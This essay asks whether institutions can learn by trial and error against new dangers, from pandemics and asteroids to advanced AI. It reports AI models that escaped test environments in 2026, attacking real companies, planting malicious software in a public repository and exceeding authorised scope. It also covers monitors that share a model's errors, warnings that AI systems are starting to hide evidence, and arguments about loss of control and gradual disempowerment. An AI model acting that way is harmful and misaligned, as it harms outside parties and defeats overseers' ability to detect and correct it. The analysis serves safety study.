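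Even this kind of transfer has a drawback. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes loose cultures as more open to new ideas and major innovation, but possibly weaker against collective risks. Strictness helps when people can contain a threat by all doing the same thing, but if nobody yet knows what to do, a society may be better off with more people who ignore convention and try something else.

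The general-purpose institutions on the defender's list had a mixed record that year. Callaghan found no sign that countries which published more science had fewer cases or deaths before vaccines arrived. *COVID-19 and the state* (2021) found that countries with more effective states did worse on average, partly because their people were older. A commentary from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, concludes that trust mattered and attributes more to state capacity than an earlier study did.

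Stopping the count before vaccines leaves out scientists' most useful contribution. They published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. Once a vaccine exists, countries that publish little science can use it too, so comparing countries is a poor way to measure what science contributed. The comparison does show that, for most of a year, having excellent laboratories did little to protect a country's people.

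### Telling transfer from hope

Anyone who expects an old institution to cope with a new threat should be able to answer these questions:

1. Which past shocks did the institution handle, and did places without it do worse?
2. What do those shocks have in common with the new threat, apart from a name such as "war" or "technology"?
3. How long did the institution take to respond, and would people have that long this time?
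4. When it failed, could people recover and try again?

Scientists have a long record of fighting diseases, including pellagra and COVID-19, and much of their method should carry over to an engineered pandemic. An engineered virus would still have a genome that laboratories could read, and probably some feature that a vaccine could target. However, someone designing a weapon could deliberately choose features that make existing vaccines useless. Experience with natural epidemics offers little guidance on this, because natural viruses are not designed to defeat vaccines.

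The last two questions are harder to answer favourably. Eleven months was very fast for a vaccine, but a deadlier virus that spread as easily could kill much of the population in that time. COVID-19 killed a small share of those it infected, so laboratories stayed open, factories made doses, and governments that had responded badly in March could do better in the autumn. If a virus killed half the people it infected, many of the technicians and drivers needed to make and deliver a vaccine might be dead, ill or unwilling to leave home.

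## How advanced AI fares on each question

Whether existing institutions can cope with AI depends on the kind of harm it causes. If a clerk pays a forged invoice, the fraud is a familiar kind, whether a person or a language model wrote the invoice. The bank may be able to trace the money, the employer can tighten its rules for approving payments, and a court can try the sender. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, there might be no bank, employer or court able to respond.

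The familiar harms already happen often. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including hacking, scams, surveillance and political influence. Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It can describe only the operations it noticed, so outsiders can't tell how many it missed. Such cases soon became routine. In November 2025, Anthropic announced what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith 2025, in Fortune), and ten months later cyber operations were one of seven areas in a periodic report.

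Selection needs many attempts, fairly quick results, and survivors who can compare what they learned, and harms like these give institutions all three. Criminals also copy whatever works, so a bank may never get far ahead of them, but it can try again after a bad year. Faulty products are similar, since a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice hurts particular people, who can complain or sue the company that sold it.

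AI could also help somebody make a biological weapon. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for this purpose. Each blocked attempt is a trial of the company's filters, but not of hospitals, quarantines or vaccine factories, which would first face an AI-designed disease only after the filters had failed somewhere.

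### One decisive trial or many ordinary ones

Permanent loss of control would mean that AI systems did things people objected to and that nobody could ever again stop or correct them. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work against dangers of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the argument for AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

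1. Developers grow an AI system more than they build it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its aims from the numbers.
2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks tends to produce one that pursues goals persistently, and these may differ from the goals its developers had in mind.
3. A system far more capable than people could prevent them from switching it off or retraining it. It would have a reason to do so, because they might interfere with its goals.
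4. Until such a system exists, engineers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to do this.
5. The first real test of the methods therefore comes when a failure can no longer be corrected.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground for years, but some differences between space and the laboratory become clear only after launch, when no mechanic can reach the probe.

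The fifth step follows easily from the third and fourth, so the argument depends mostly on the third. The third step is most convincing if capability jumps quickly from one level to the next. If capability rises slowly, and several companies have systems of similar strength, some system may cause serious but limited damage before any could cause permanent damage. In the online answers that accompany their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such warnings may occur, but think they will help only if people have prepared to act on them.

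The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a much calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations adopting those products. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers as well as buy motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption of AI to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Before a hospital or power company trusts an AI system with important decisions, the system has to prove reliable in less important ones, where many of its faults should appear.

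Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars looks a lot like selection. Uber and Cruise had serious accidents and gave up their robotaxi programmes, while Waymo built a better safety record and expanded. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that how much damage an AI system can do depends on what people let it do, as well as on how intelligent it is. They would therefore limit its access and use audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, much as engineers do with other machinery.

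Much of the dispute depends on whether safeguards fail independently. If a developer has five safeguards that each fail one time in five, and the failures are independent, all five will fail at once about one time in 3,000. If whatever defeats one also defeats the others, all five will fail one time in five, and four of them add nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary engineering requires failures to be closer to independent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable system to look for a weakness that all the safeguards share.

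In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made the calmer view more precise in a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can do, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

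Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary correction to work because they expect the most capable AI systems to arrive slowly and spread even more slowly. They don't claim it would work against every possible AI. Their forecast of slow arrival and spread could turn out to be wrong, and people can check it against events.

### What people learned from the failures of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested ordinary correction. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. One had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, announced three similar cases on 30 July, and added a fourth in September.

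Anthropic analysed its cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Each model was doing an exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the exercise had left it connected. The models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products. They behaved in different ways:

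- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. In most reruns from earlier points in the record, it kept going.
- Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.
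- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the testers had authorised in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

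These failures did real damage, but plenty of people were left to study them, so they count as trials. The companies learned in stages, and their early lessons were partly wrong.

Even finding the failures took time. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records but missed some tests that also had internet access. The fourth incident happened in January and went unnoticed until August. The company then searched 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

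In July, Anthropic diagnosed the cases as closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe that they were attacking simulated targets. By September it had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also blamed two faults in the models: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and a willingness to cause harm to finish it. Mowshowitz's list of a critic's complaints against the company includes a letter to Congress that blamed the misconfiguration, a claim Anthropic later walked back. American doctors made a comparable mistake when they blamed pellagra on an infection, although Anthropic corrected itself in weeks.

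Disconnecting the tests from the internet would be enough if the fault lay only in the set-up. But if the models also reason badly about whether their actions do harm, they could do so in other settings.

Anthropic did both kinds of repair. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes changes made in the month after the first disclosure. The company isolated its tests better, added monitoring, set conditions for outside partners, and began testing for the faults it had found. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved that way about 30 per cent of the time.

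That is a large improvement, but its meaning is uncertain. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows how they would behave if the surroundings were real. Anthropic also found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, although it has some evidence that more alignment training reduces it.

The same analysis bears on the dispute about safeguards. Anthropic checked whether several monitoring systems would have caught the three main incidents. Its new system for blocking actions as they happen caught them reliably. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it made the same mistake as the model and classed the environment as simulated. As Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, one error defeated both the model's own restraint and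 a safeguard meant to catch it. The blocking system would still have worked, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

The incidents are harder to fit with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that slow adoption will give people time. These models did harm before anyone had adopted them, while their makers were still finding out what they could do. A hospital's caution about buying an AI system does not protect it from one that escapes from the laboratory. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

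Anthropic says its earlier testing had not anticipated the incidents. It had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. It now runs one, which better protects it against the failure it has already had, much as villagers might rebuild above the level of the last flood. The company expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

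Anthropic could also learn as much as it did because the models hadn't hidden anything; it found no attempt to conceal evidence in these four cases. On 6 October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that the tools for observing them should be protected like critical security systems. If a model can hide a small failure, the failure may repeat many times without anyone learning from it.

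### How governments and companies responded

Outside institutions responded within months, though not always because of the incidents. The link is clearest for the European Commission. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), says the office asked about the summer's incidents after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was studying the replies and might open formal investigations that month. Fines could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

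On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six of them work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, though Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it expanded METR's access because more powerful models need more demanding risk assessments and it can't publish all of the relevant information. It had also promised stronger outside assessment the month before. The summer's incidents may have influenced that promise, but Anthropic doesn't say so in the announcement.

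Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the incidents, together with an apparent acceleration in AI progress, led a number of researchers and industry leaders to favour slowing AI development. But Cotra describes the science of loss of control as "nascent", and says that companies' claims about safety are mostly too vague to verify. Outside evaluators would therefore do more good by producing and publishing evidence than by certifying what companies already say.

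That is a reason to be careful about counting these responses as learning. Six evaluators working inside a company can discover things that nobody outside could. But if other companies and scientists can't see the evidence, they can't copy what worked or notice what the evaluators got wrong. In Henrich's model of skills, the number of people who learn from one another determines whether knowledge grows, and secrecy keeps that number small.

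### Whether lessons from weaker models carry over

Every lesson of 2026 came from models that people could still stop. The argument about a single decisive trial depends on whether those lessons apply to stronger models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on a record of earlier trials. It argues that the company's experience with previous models makes it unlikely that the current ones have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Among the argument's limits, it lists the possibility that conditions could change, with a model's abilities and tendencies shifting suddenly as models get larger.

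In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as fairly lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

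The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that an AI developer's models have good aims. Suppose that one developer has made models with good aims, and another has made models that have bad aims but are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Neither has had a catastrophe, so an observer can't use that fact to tell which developer is which. Similarly, if a village's river has never risen more than a metre, the village's record doesn't show whether a two-metre dyke is sound. Weak models with bad aims pose little risk of catastrophe until they become stronger, just as an unsound dyke poses little risk until the river rises.

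Smaller failures distinguish between the two developers to some extent, so the 2026 incidents are useful. Some of the practical lessons should also carry over. Testers of any model need to know whether it has internet access, and records of what it did will help them whatever its abilities. Lessons about a model's goals, or how it reasons when nobody is watching, are less secure, because training may have fixed the fault or may have taught the model to behave well in tests that resemble the old ones.

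Anthropic researcher evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, similarly considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. One difficulty is that models' work will become harder to check. People can still check much of what today's models produce by reading it, but future models will take on work that people can't follow.

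Evaluators also need to know when a model has become so capable that earlier lessons no longer apply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. The point at which a safety method stops working may therefore be hardest to detect when people most need to detect it.

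### AI's pace and the pace of institutions

Even lessons that carry over are useful only if institutions can apply them in time. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They reason that AI systems may soon do most research, and that the amount of research these systems can do is growing far faster than the number of human scientists.

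They imagine the inventions of the past hundred years arriving in ten, while people think and negotiate at their usual speed. At ten times the pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours. American states took about forty years to replace their old law on industrial accidents. If a legislature took that long during such a period, technology would advance as much as it normally does in 400 years before the new law passed.

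Current measurements show AI progress speeding up, but they don't yet show anything like a tenfold acceleration of technology in general. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings:

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
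| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI itself | Perhaps 80 per cent |

The index measures performance on well-specified tasks, so a doubling doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are twice as useful, let alone that medicine or weaponry is changing twice as fast. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario begins with AI speeding up AI research, and METR's findings suggest that this has started, though outsiders can't see all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

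In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that time is running out. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Mowshowitz says a simple extrapolation puts this less than a year away. The measurement alone doesn't establish that, since a rate that has doubled once may double again or level off. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but the company redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

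Even a doubling of the pace at which models improve makes institutions slower relative to them. About four and a half months passed between OpenAI's disclosure in July and the Commission's study of the companies' replies in December. At twice the earlier pace, models improved as much in that time as they once did in nine months. By September, Anthropic was already comparing Mythos 5 with two newer models.

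The AI Act, the law behind the inquiry, took longer. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over those models only in August 2026, shortly after the first incidents became public. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers already disagree about whether the law covers these incidents, and some argue that a research exemption applies to the tests in which the models escaped.

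A company's own rules can also lag. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. METR published that judgment in November, almost four months later.

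### Whether AI can speed up institutions

A defender of existing institutions can reply that AI will make those institutions faster too. For example, when Anthropic searched its own records, it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out of 481 million. At five minutes per record, a person would have needed nearly 400 years of full-time work. Regulators could use similar tools to read companies' disclosures, and courts could use them to get through evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend using AI to help people reason and make decisions.

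How much AI can speed up a process depends on the parts it can't shorten. If AI can do a share *a* of a procedure instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole procedure runs at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. A law that takes five years, two of them spent on research and drafting, would still take three if AI did that work instantly. The remaining time goes to elections, hearings, bargaining and appeals, and some of it protects people. Few would consider it an improvement, for example, if a court decided faster by not letting the accused reply.

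Using AI to check AI does not provide a fully independent check, since the monitor can share the errors of the model it checks. Faster tools also help both sides of a dispute. Even if AI lets a regulator read a thousand documents in an hour, a company that wants to delay an inquiry may use it to write ten thousand.

Timing matters most. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could leave many problems for more capable AI to help solve, but they argue that some decisions, such as who controls the most powerful systems, will come before that help is available and may be hard to reverse. For example, a tool that makes government much faster in 2030 can't help with a decision made in 2028.

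### When institutions no longer need people

Besides missing trials, lessons that may not carry over, and slow institutions, advanced AI may pose a different kind of problem. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose control of their societies, without any AI system rebelling or any single disaster, because AI would weaken the reason institutions have served people.

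On their account, institutions have looked after people partly because people voted, bought things and protested, and partly because institutions couldn't function without them:

1. Firms need workers, so they pay wages. Workers spend their wages on what they want, and firms prosper by producing it.
2. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that treats them too badly loses revenue, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.
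3. Songs, beliefs and ideologies have needed human minds to spread, which limits how harmful they can be to the people who hold them.

If AI can do the work more cheaply, all three kinds of dependence weaken. A firm can grow without paying many wages, a state can collect its revenue from a few AI companies, and AI systems can write and pass on ideas for one another. These changes also reinforce each other. As wealth moves to firms that employ few people, those firms gain influence over the law, and the government depends more on their taxes than on taxes from its citizens' incomes.

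The conditions of cultural selection have changed. Hayek argued that rules lasted because they helped the groups that had them to prevail. As long as a group needed healthy, educated and fairly contented people to prevail, this selection also tended to favour rules that were good for people. The manioc recipes were safe only alongside fish, and a parliament may similarly have protected its citizens for centuries on the condition, unstated in its constitution, that the state needed them.

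Selection could even make things worse. Suppose firms that leave nearly all their decisions to AI grow 20 per cent a year faster than firms that keep people in charge. If they start with 1 per cent of the market, they will have half of it in about 25 years, and sooner if other firms copy them. There would be plenty of trials, since firms compete every day and can see the results quickly. Selection would work as the theory describes, but it would favour firms that do without people.

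This is why slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, is less reassuring about disempowerment than about a sudden loss of control. Disempowerment would happen through adoption. Each step might be popular, as cheaper services usually are, and no step would give anyone obvious grounds to sue.

Still, the argument may underrate how long institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Retired people supply little labour, yet democracies pay them pensions and politicians court their votes. Norway remained a democracy after oil wealth reduced its government's dependence on taxing workers. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and many oil-funded states without such institutions have been much less accountable to their citizens. Norway also still needs teachers, nurses and soldiers, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed almost no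 human labour.

Another objection is that somebody would own the AI systems. If the owners stayed in control, most people might lose power while a few gained a great deal. That would be a more familiar danger, which societies have some experience of limiting through constitutions. But the owners would face competition too, and an owner who insisted on understanding every decision might lose to one who didn't. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but don't measure it, and no society has yet tested it by running without human labour.

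### The harms compared

For each kind of harm, the table gives a judgment on the questions asked so far. The judgments are least certain for harms that nobody has yet seen from beginning to end.

| AI harm | Does Hayek's theory back the old rules? | Did selection shape them? | Trials so far | Are the lessons kept? | Does the threat change faster than the rules? | Do old adaptations carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
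| Fraud | Yes, the problem recurs | Partly, with much deliberate design | Very many | Yes, losses keep repeating them | Sometimes | Mostly |
| Cyberattacks | Partly | Little, most rules are recent designs | Many | Mostly | Often | Mostly, while the damage stays local |
| Product failures | Yes, for liability law | Partly | Many | Usually | Sometimes | Well, if victims can identify the maker |
| Models escaping from tests | No, the problem is new | No, companies and legislators designed them | A handful | So far, but it is too early to judge | Yes, models change within months | Partly, and less surely for stronger models |
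| AI-assisted pandemic | No, it would be rare and severe | Only against natural disease | Blocked attempts, no known outbreak | They may fade between epidemics | Probably | Partly, if laboratories and factories keep working |
| Gradual disempowerment | Only while groups need people to prevail | Yes, when institutions needed people | None complete | Hard to keep without a clear disaster | Possibly | Doubtful |
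| Sudden, permanent loss of control | No | No | None | Nobody could act on them afterwards | Probably | Unknown |

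## What to do when a threat has had no trials

Hayek left entirely new problems to legislators, who could set up an agency tomorrow to stop people from losing control of AI. But the agency, like the courts, would have had no chance to learn by trial and error how to prevent that.

However, the two options are untested in different ways. An old court has handled ordinary business for centuries, so people know what it costs and how officials abuse it. A new agency is at least designed for the right danger, but nobody knows whether it will attract good staff or end up serving the companies it regulates. This is a reason to keep the old institutions when building the new one, where possible, so that a bad design does less damage.

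### What design can draw on

Selection works only on what has already happened. Designers can also use theory, analogy, experiment and rehearsal.

Theory lets people estimate the chance of an event they have never seen. In February 1982, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, calculate that if 200 people live within a mile of a reactor, the chance of an accident that kills one of them should be at most 1 in 10,000 per year, and the chance of one that kills ten at most 1 in 100,000. A hundred reactors that only just met the second limit would have such an accident about once in 1,000 years, so experience can't show whether they meet it. Engineers instead list the sequences of failures that could cause an accident and estimate the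 chance of each step from long experience with pumps and pipes. Their estimate will be too low if they miss a sequence, or if two safety systems that look independent share a weakness.

Designers can borrow by analogy from institutions that deal with other dangers. For example, an AI inspectorate could copy the inspectors who visit nuclear plants. But the analogy may fail on the most important point, because enriching uranium takes a large plant that inspectors can find, while a thief could carry away a stolen AI model on a few disks.

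Experiments can test the parts of a system. In the early 1950s, engineers feared that boiling water would make reactors hard to control, so they let water boil in small experimental reactors and found that the reactors were not hard to control. Testing the whole system is harder. Morone and Woodhouse point out that a meltdown could follow many different courses, so even several deliberate meltdowns would probably settle little.

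Rehearsals test how people would respond to a threat. In October 2016, British officials spent three days acting out a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. The government had not carried out many of the recommendations when COVID-19 arrived, and a public inquiry later found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A rehearsal covers only what its planners thought of, and it doesn't help unless somebody acts on the results.

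Even a designer who uses all of these methods won't know how the whole institution will behave when the danger is real and frightened officials have to act on bad information.

### Small steps and their limits

In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom defended the way officials usually work. An official following the textbook method first settles the objectives and then compares all the policies that might achieve them. Lindblom's officials instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, a method he called successive limited comparisons. They choose their goals and policies together, as the summary *"Muddling Through"?* explains. They try a policy, see what happens and adjust it.

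Lindblom thought this was often better than the textbook method because nobody can foresee all the effects of a large change, but after a small one an official can check the prediction and correct any mistake. Critics feared that such officials would overlook important effects. *Assessing incrementalism* recounts his reply that every important interest has a watchdog, so a policy that harms one will meet resistance.

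The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that small steps are adequate only under three conditions:

1. The results of present policy are tolerable, so that slight improvements are enough.
2. The problem stays much the same.
3. The means of dealing with it stay much the same.

Advanced AI fails the last two conditions, because the models and the tools for studying them change within months. The first condition is misleading for any danger that has not yet struck. A coastal town with no evacuation plan, for example, has tolerable results until a tsunami hits. Lindblom's watchdogs also help less, because a disaster that hasn't happened has no victims to form a lobby.

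In a 1979 essay, Lindblom argued that many small steps in quick succession can change a society faster than an occasional large reform. That is a good answer to the charge that his method protects the status quo. But people who take steps quickly may also run into a danger before they see the results of earlier steps. AI companies mostly improve their models step by step, and nobody can be sure in advance which step will produce a model that people can't stop.

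Dror's conditions show where small steps may fail, but large reforms have no better record against a new danger. A third option is to change the situation until small steps can work.

### Creating the missing conditions

Morone and Woodhouse, two political scientists who had worked for Lindblom at Yale, recommend this. They began by asking why the United States had avoided catastrophe after adopting nuclear power, tens of thousands of chemicals and genetic engineering, when critics had predicted disaster from each.

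They argue that trial and error works when errors are mild enough to bear and when results arrive promptly and make sense. If one of these conditions is missing, regulators should try to create it:

| Obstacle | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An error could be catastrophic | Contain the damage before starting | Early genetic engineering |
| Results arrive too late | Try several approaches at once | Enriching uranium for the first atomic bomb |
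| The cause of a result is unclear | Run controlled pilot programmes | American experiments with guaranteed incomes |
| An emergency leaves no time to learn | Practise on simulated emergencies | Training pilots and air traffic controllers |

Their best case is recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s, biologists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and start an epidemic. American regulators proceeded as follows:

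1. They prohibited the most dangerous experiments.
2. They graded the others by risk and required stricter containment for the riskier ones.
3. Scientists deliberately tested the worst cases they could think of, mostly in the strain of bacteria that laboratories used most.
4. When the results were reassuring, the regulators relaxed the rules a little and scientists tested the remaining fears.

In one worst-case experiment, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria, then gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

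This is a sensible procedure, but the case is weak evidence that it prevents catastrophes. The research turned out to be much safer than people had feared, so the containment was never severely tested. Morone and Woodhouse also call it the easiest of their problems, because laboratories could contain the organisms and simulate the worst outcomes. They acknowledge that the United States' good record might be partly luck. They also consider only that country, which excludes the 1984 leak from an American-owned plant in Bhopal that killed several thousand people.

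In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky criticized a form of excessive caution he called trial without error, the principle that nobody may try something new without first showing that it is safe. Often only a trial can show whether something is safe, so forbidding trials also prevents learning. It also leaves people exposed to old dangers that the new thing might have reduced. If regulators had permanently banned recombinant DNA research, diabetics would not have had the human insulin made by altered bacteria that the United States approved in 1982.

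When people can't predict what will go wrong, Wildavsky favored resilience, the ability to recover from harm, over anticipation. A country that spends heavily on a hundred predicted dangers, most of which never occur, has less money left to respond to one that nobody predicted.

This argument is strong for medicines and machines, but resilience requires that some people survive to recover. Against a danger that could kill everyone, the best version of his advice is to forbid any trial that might be fatal and run as many smaller ones as possible. That is hard to apply to AI, because training a much more capable model may be both the most informative trial and the most dangerous.

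### Different rules and near misses

Another way to get more trials is to let different jurisdictions try different rules. American states did this with compensation for industrial accidents, and the slower ones could copy those that had gone first.

When a danger is global, variety in rules can be harmful. Suppose ten countries regulate AI differently, and each country's rules leave a 1 per cent chance per year of a catastrophe that would destroy all ten. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is nearly 10 per cent per year, and after a catastrophe no country would remain to copy the best rules. Variety is useful for rules on fraud, faulty products and the reporting of accidents, where one country can fail and the others can learn from it. For the most dangerous experiments, a common minimum standard makes more sense.

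Near misses provide trials without the full harm of a disaster. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of a reactor core melted, but the average radiation dose to people within fifty miles was less than 1 per cent of their yearly dose from natural sources. According to Morone and Woodhouse, regulators responded by changing operators' training, control panels and emergency procedures. American airlines learn from much smaller events. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, so investigators can study flights that landed safely.

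People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets from several previous flights. Managers took the safe return of those flights as a sign that the seals had some margin of safety. To learn from a near miss, somebody has to ask how close it came to disaster and have the authority to stop the next launch.

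### Defence against asteroids

Asteroid defence is a good example of an institution that people built before the disaster it guards against. There is no reliable record of a large asteroid striking the Earth in historical times. But in 1980, a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez and the geologist Walter Alvarez argued that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark scars as wide as the Earth.

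Four years later, NASA set out to find within a decade 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and it reached that goal a couple of years late. In 2005, Congress asked it to find 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half.

The new programme borrowed little from earlier experience of disasters. It relied on decades of practice with telescopes and spacecraft, and on the physics of orbits, which was among the best-tested theories in science and which astronomers had checked against the planets for three centuries.

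NASA has also tested the defence itself. On 26 September 2022, it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that circled a larger one every 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA had said shortening the orbit by 73 seconds would count as success, and the collision shortened it by about 33 minutes. Debris flying off the surface added greatly to the push, and nobody had been able to predict confidently how much it would add.

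The warning system had a trial in early 2025, when astronomers briefly put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent. Further observations ruled out an impact that year. The system can still miss smaller objects. In 2013, one about 20 metres wide arrived unseen from the direction of the Sun and exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring some 1,500 people.

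Nobody has yet deflected a much larger asteroid, or deflected any asteroid at short notice. No government has had to decide whether to accept the risk that a partly successful deflection would move the point of impact from one country to another.

These achievements give only modest encouragement about AI. People can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, and the asteroid doesn't react to an approaching spacecraft. No theory predicts a new AI model's behaviour nearly so well, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

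### The ozone treaty as a partial case

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Morone and Woodhouse note that the United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays based on the theory, without direct evidence of harm. They still allowed other uses, at first because these seemed more essential and later because the danger appeared to be shrinking.

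The theory was right about the danger but predicted its size poorly. In 1979, an American scientific panel estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy more than 16 per cent of the world's ozone. By 1984, the estimate had fallen to between 2 and 4 per cent. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic base had fallen by about a third. An American satellite had recorded similar values, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as possible errors because they were so low.

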